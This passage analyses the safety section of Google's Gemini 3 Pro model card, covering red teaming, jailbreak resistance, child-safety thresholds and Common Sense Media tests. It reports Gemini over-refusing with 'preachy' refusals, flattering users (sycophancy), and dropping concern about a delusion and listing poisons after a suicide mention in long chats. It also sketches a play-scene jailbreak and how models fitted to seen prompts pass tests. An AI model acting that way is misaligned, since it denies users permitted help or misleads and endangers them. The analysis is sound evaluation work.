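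A small decline can still count as "similar", so the word is consistent with the slightly worse image result in the automated tests. "No egregious concerns" doesn't rule out lesser ones, and Google describes none. Google also doesn't name the problems that the testers added. One may be sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, because Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists less sycophancy among Gemini 3's improvements.

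The value of the findings depends on how hard the testers tried, since a specialist who fails to break a model after a month of attempts provides better evidence than one who gives up after an afternoon. In the February 2026 report, Google says its Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images and video, but it doesn't break that number down by model. It's reasonable that Google gives no violation rate, because red teamers look for unexpected failures and don't try to estimate how common they are. It could still have published the hours spent and the kinds of problems found.

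### Assurance evaluations and the Council

The Gemini 3 Pro card puts its statements about child-safety thresholds and "similar or improved" performance under human red teaming. Three months earlier, in the Deep Think card of August 2025, Google used nearly the same sentences about assurance evaluations, its internal tests for release decisions. The Gemini 3 Pro card doesn't mention assurance evaluations.

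In the November version, Google also removed the clause "but prompt sets are held out to prevent overfitting", which was in the August version. It kept the first half of the sentence, which says that high-level findings go back to the model team.

Held-out prompts matter because developers can improve a test result without fixing the underlying problem. If they see that a model explained how to make a certain poison, they can train it to refuse that question. It will then pass when asked the same question again, but may still answer a reworded version. If developers learn only that the model is weak on dangerous content, they have to work on the general problem. Even general feedback can fit a model to the test over many rounds, but much more slowly.

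The assurance results for the 2.5 models were also qualitative, but more specific than anything in the Gemini 3 Pro card. In May 2025, Google reported low violation rates for the March version of 2.5 Pro and said it was safer than Gemini 1.5. For the May update, it reported an assurance result only for child safety. In the technical report on the 2.5 models, Google added that prompts with images had a relatively high violation rate, and that rates tended to be slightly higher when the model's reasoning was visible. It also found that the models were more likely to make unfounded guesses about people with lighter skin in photos.

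The missing assurance results matter more because of the weakness with images. Gemini 3 Pro's largest decline from its predecessor in the automated safety tests was also on images, and a result on held-out prompts would help show whether that decline was real.

Google probably kept some form of release testing and described it under another heading. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google says the human red teamers sit outside the development team, which it said only of the assurance evaluators in the 2.5 cards. The launch thresholds also imply a test that could delay a release. But readers can't tell whether the developers had seen the prompts.

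For Gemini 3 Pro, Google also does not name the body that made the release decision and mentions only "Ethics & Safety Reviews". In the 2.5 Pro and Deep Think cards, Google wrote that the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the assurance data and "made release decisions". In the technical report, the Council only "informs" those decisions.

In February 2026, a few months after the launch, Google wrote that Google DeepMind's "Launch Review forum" approves model releases. The forum could be the Council under a new name, its replacement, or a separate body that takes the Council's advice. Google hasn't said who approved Gemini 3 Pro or on what evidence.

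### Automated red teaming

Google also published less about automated red teaming than it had for the 2.5 models. In the technical report it gave actual failure rates for five models, where lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Dangerous-content violations | Helpfulness violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.2% | 8.1% |
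| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.3% | 9.5% |

The attacking software looked for both unhelpful and dangerous responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of both. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more helpful than 2.0 Flash but slightly worse on dangerous content. Its model card shows the same trade-off.

The rates depend partly on the attackers, and better attackers would probably find more weaknesses. But the rates show how often the attacks worked, while the Gemini 3 Pro card reports only changes from an older model, and none for this method. Success rates for the same attackers against 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro would have been the most direct support for the card's claim that the new model resists manipulation better.

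### The child-safety thresholds

For child safety, Google says Gemini 3 Pro "satisfied required launch thresholds" that expert teams had developed. This is a stronger claim than "similar or improved", because a model can be better than its predecessor and still not be good enough. If the thresholds were fixed in advance, Google also couldn't adjust them to suit the result.

The claim establishes that Google had a minimum standard for child safety and judged that the model met it. It doesn't tell readers:

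- what the thresholds were, or whether Google had changed them since the 2.5 models
- what the tests contained, and how many prompts they used
- whether the model passed easily or only just
- whether every category had its own threshold, or a good result in one could offset a bad result in another

Google has good reason to keep its test prompts about child sexual abuse private, since they could help offenders and publishing them would make the test easier to train for. Those concerns don't apply to the thresholds or to the margin by which the model passed. Google said the models in the 2.5 family were "meeting or improving upon" the thresholds, but it says only that Gemini 3 Pro satisfied them.

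"Child safety" is also ambiguous. It could mean preventing the model from producing material related to the sexual abuse and exploitation of children, which the first of the six policies covers and which a model should refuse to produce for anyone. It could also mean the broader question of whether a chatbot is safe for children to use, which involves things like age-appropriate answers and the model's response to a child in distress. Google says the thresholds are meant "to protect children online", which could cover either.

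### Common Sense Media's ratings

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, gave an overall rating of "High Risk" to both the under-13 version of Gemini and the version with teen protections. Its report, *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (5 September 2025), concluded that both appeared to be the adult product with extra safety features.

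Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025) examines Gemini's safety for teenagers. Across 13 mental health topics, testers found that Gemini handled obvious warning signs in short exchanges but missed subtler ones in longer conversations. It encouraged a user who showed signs of mania, and it dropped its concern about a possible delusion when the user said nothing was wrong. It also gave test accounts specific instructions for getting illegal drugs. In one conversation, Gemini responded with crisis resources when a tester mentioned suicide, but then listed poisonous household chemicals when the tester asked which ones were poisonous.

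The last example shows how a model could pass a content test and still put a child at risk. A list of poisonous cleaning products is ordinary safety information that a parent might need. It was dangerous here only because of what the user had said earlier, so a grader that saw only the final question and answer would probably pass the response.

These ratings don't contradict Google's claim about Gemini 3 Pro, since they came out more than two months before the model and covered whole products, including filters and account settings. Some findings were also favorable on the subject Google's thresholds most likely cover. The teen version refused sexual and romantic role-play, and Common Sense Media noted that it had additional safeguards against child sexual abuse material.

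Common Sense Media's later assessment, *Gemini K–12* (9 January 2026), also rates the version for schools "High Risk". The testers again found that safety declined in long conversations, and again got a list of poisonous chemicals after a statement about self-harm. They credited Gemini with ending conversations it detects as unsafe, which limits the problem. The assessment is dated after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, but that doesn't establish which model the testers used.

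In July 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media gave its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk", to two AI features of Google Search, AI Overview and AI Mode. Gemini 3 Pro had been available in AI Mode, but Google had released newer models by the time of these tests, so the rating isn't evidence about Gemini 3 Pro. The assessment is more useful as an example of a published threshold. *Google Search* (2026) sets a minimum rate of 95% for giving a hotline or medical referral when a prompt clearly calls for one, citing standards for human crisis services. On 214 such prompts per feature, AI Overview gave the right resource 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%. On the prompts about suicidal thoughts, AI Mode did so 96% of the time.

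Readers can see from these figures that AI Mode missed the 95% standard by 18 points overall but met it on one of the most serious topics, and they can argue that 95% is too strict or too lenient. Google's statement about Gemini 3 Pro doesn't let them compare the model's results with a standard or judge the standard itself.

Google rejected the July findings. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the queries "ambiguous and contrived" and unrepresentative of how people use Search. The company also said it could not recreate the results. The first objection is fair if someone reads 58% as the success rate for real searches. But red teaming, including Google's own, also uses contrived prompts, because it aims to find failures before users do. Common Sense Media says Google had seen a draft and reported making changes to address some of the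 prompts, which could make those failures hard to reproduce.

Common Sense Media may have a conflict of interest because it receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It says funders have no role in its tests, and Axios notes that it has also criticized ChatGPT and Claude.

### The six mitigations

Google lists six mitigations for Gemini 3 Pro and describes the list as incomplete. The card doesn't explain them, but the technical report on the 2.5 models covers most of them:

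- Dataset filtering removes harmful material before training. For Gemini 3 Pro this included pornographic and violent content, and content that breaks laws on child sexual abuse material.
- Conditional pre-training usually means labeling training text, for example by how toxic it is, so that the model learns what kind of writing goes with each label. Developers can then use the label for harmless text to steer the model.
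- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good responses. For the 2.5 models, Google used it to correct needless refusals as well as policy violations.
- Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback rewards the model for better responses. Part of the reward reflects people's choices between responses, and part comes from a "critic", another model that grades responses against written criteria.
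- Safety policies and desiderata are the goals of the training. The desiderata for the 2.5 models were to help the user whenever the policies allow it, and to refuse respectfully without assuming bad intent.
- Product-level mitigations work outside the model. A safety filter, for example, can block a harmful response before the user sees it.

Google has listed the same six mitigations since April 2025, so the list can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro broke the content policies less often than 2.5 Pro on text prompts. Google may have used better training examples or a stricter critic, but neither change would appear in the list.

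Google doesn't say whether the last item, the product filters, was on during the tests, so it's unclear whether any of the results describe the model alone or the model with filters. If a model breaks a policy on 5% of test prompts and a filter catches four out of five of those responses, the violation rate is 5% without the filter and 1% with it. The 1% figure is closer to what users of a filtered product would see. A filter can also block harmless responses, so a test without it could understate how often users get needless refusals.

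Google DeepMind was clearer about Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download and run. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the Gemma team ran all safety tests without filters to measure the model's own behavior. It also says Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". Together, these statements suggest that Google tests Gemini without filters too.

That inference isn't certain. People who download Gemma can run it without Google's filters, so it makes sense to test it that way, whereas Google controls the Gemini app. The evaluations must also differ somewhat, because the Gemma report lists only five policies and leaves out medical advice. The 2.5 technical report provides better evidence. In it, Google says it gave the assurance findings to product teams to help them add protections such as filters, which would make most sense if the model was tested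 before those filters were in place.

### Known limitations and main risks

Google lists the limits of Gemini 3 Pro in two places. Under "Known Limitations", it mentions hallucination (presenting false information as fact) and occasional slowness or timeouts. The Deep Think card describes both limits in the same sentences. Slowness has little to do with content safety, but hallucination is relevant because a made-up claim about a drug could break the policy on medical advice.

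The content-safety section ends with the "main risks", one of which is jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a play. Google says Gemini 3 Pro is less vulnerable to them than 2.5 Pro, but calls them "still an open research problem". Developers who build products on Gemini 3 Pro should therefore assume that some users will get past its refusals, and shouldn't rely on the model alone.

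The other risk is "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations". Google doesn't specify whether the answers become less safe or just less useful, though listing the risk in the safety section suggests they become less safe. Common Sense Media found this kind of decline in Gemini products before and after the card came out. Google also doesn't say whether any of the five automated tests go beyond a single prompt and response. If they don't, the scores could all be accurate without measuring a risk that Google considers one of the two most important.

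The May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed over-refusal and tone as the main safety limitations, and said that refusals could still come across as "preachy". The Deep Think card also listed over-refusal. The Gemini 3 Pro card doesn't include either problem among its limitations or risks.

Dropping tone from the stated limitations makes sense because the tone score improved, but dropping over-refusal is harder to justify when the rate of unjustified refusals almost certainly rose. Google may consider jailbreaks the more serious problem, with good reason. Still, someone deciding whether to move from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro would want to know that one of the old model's main stated weaknesses has probably got worse.
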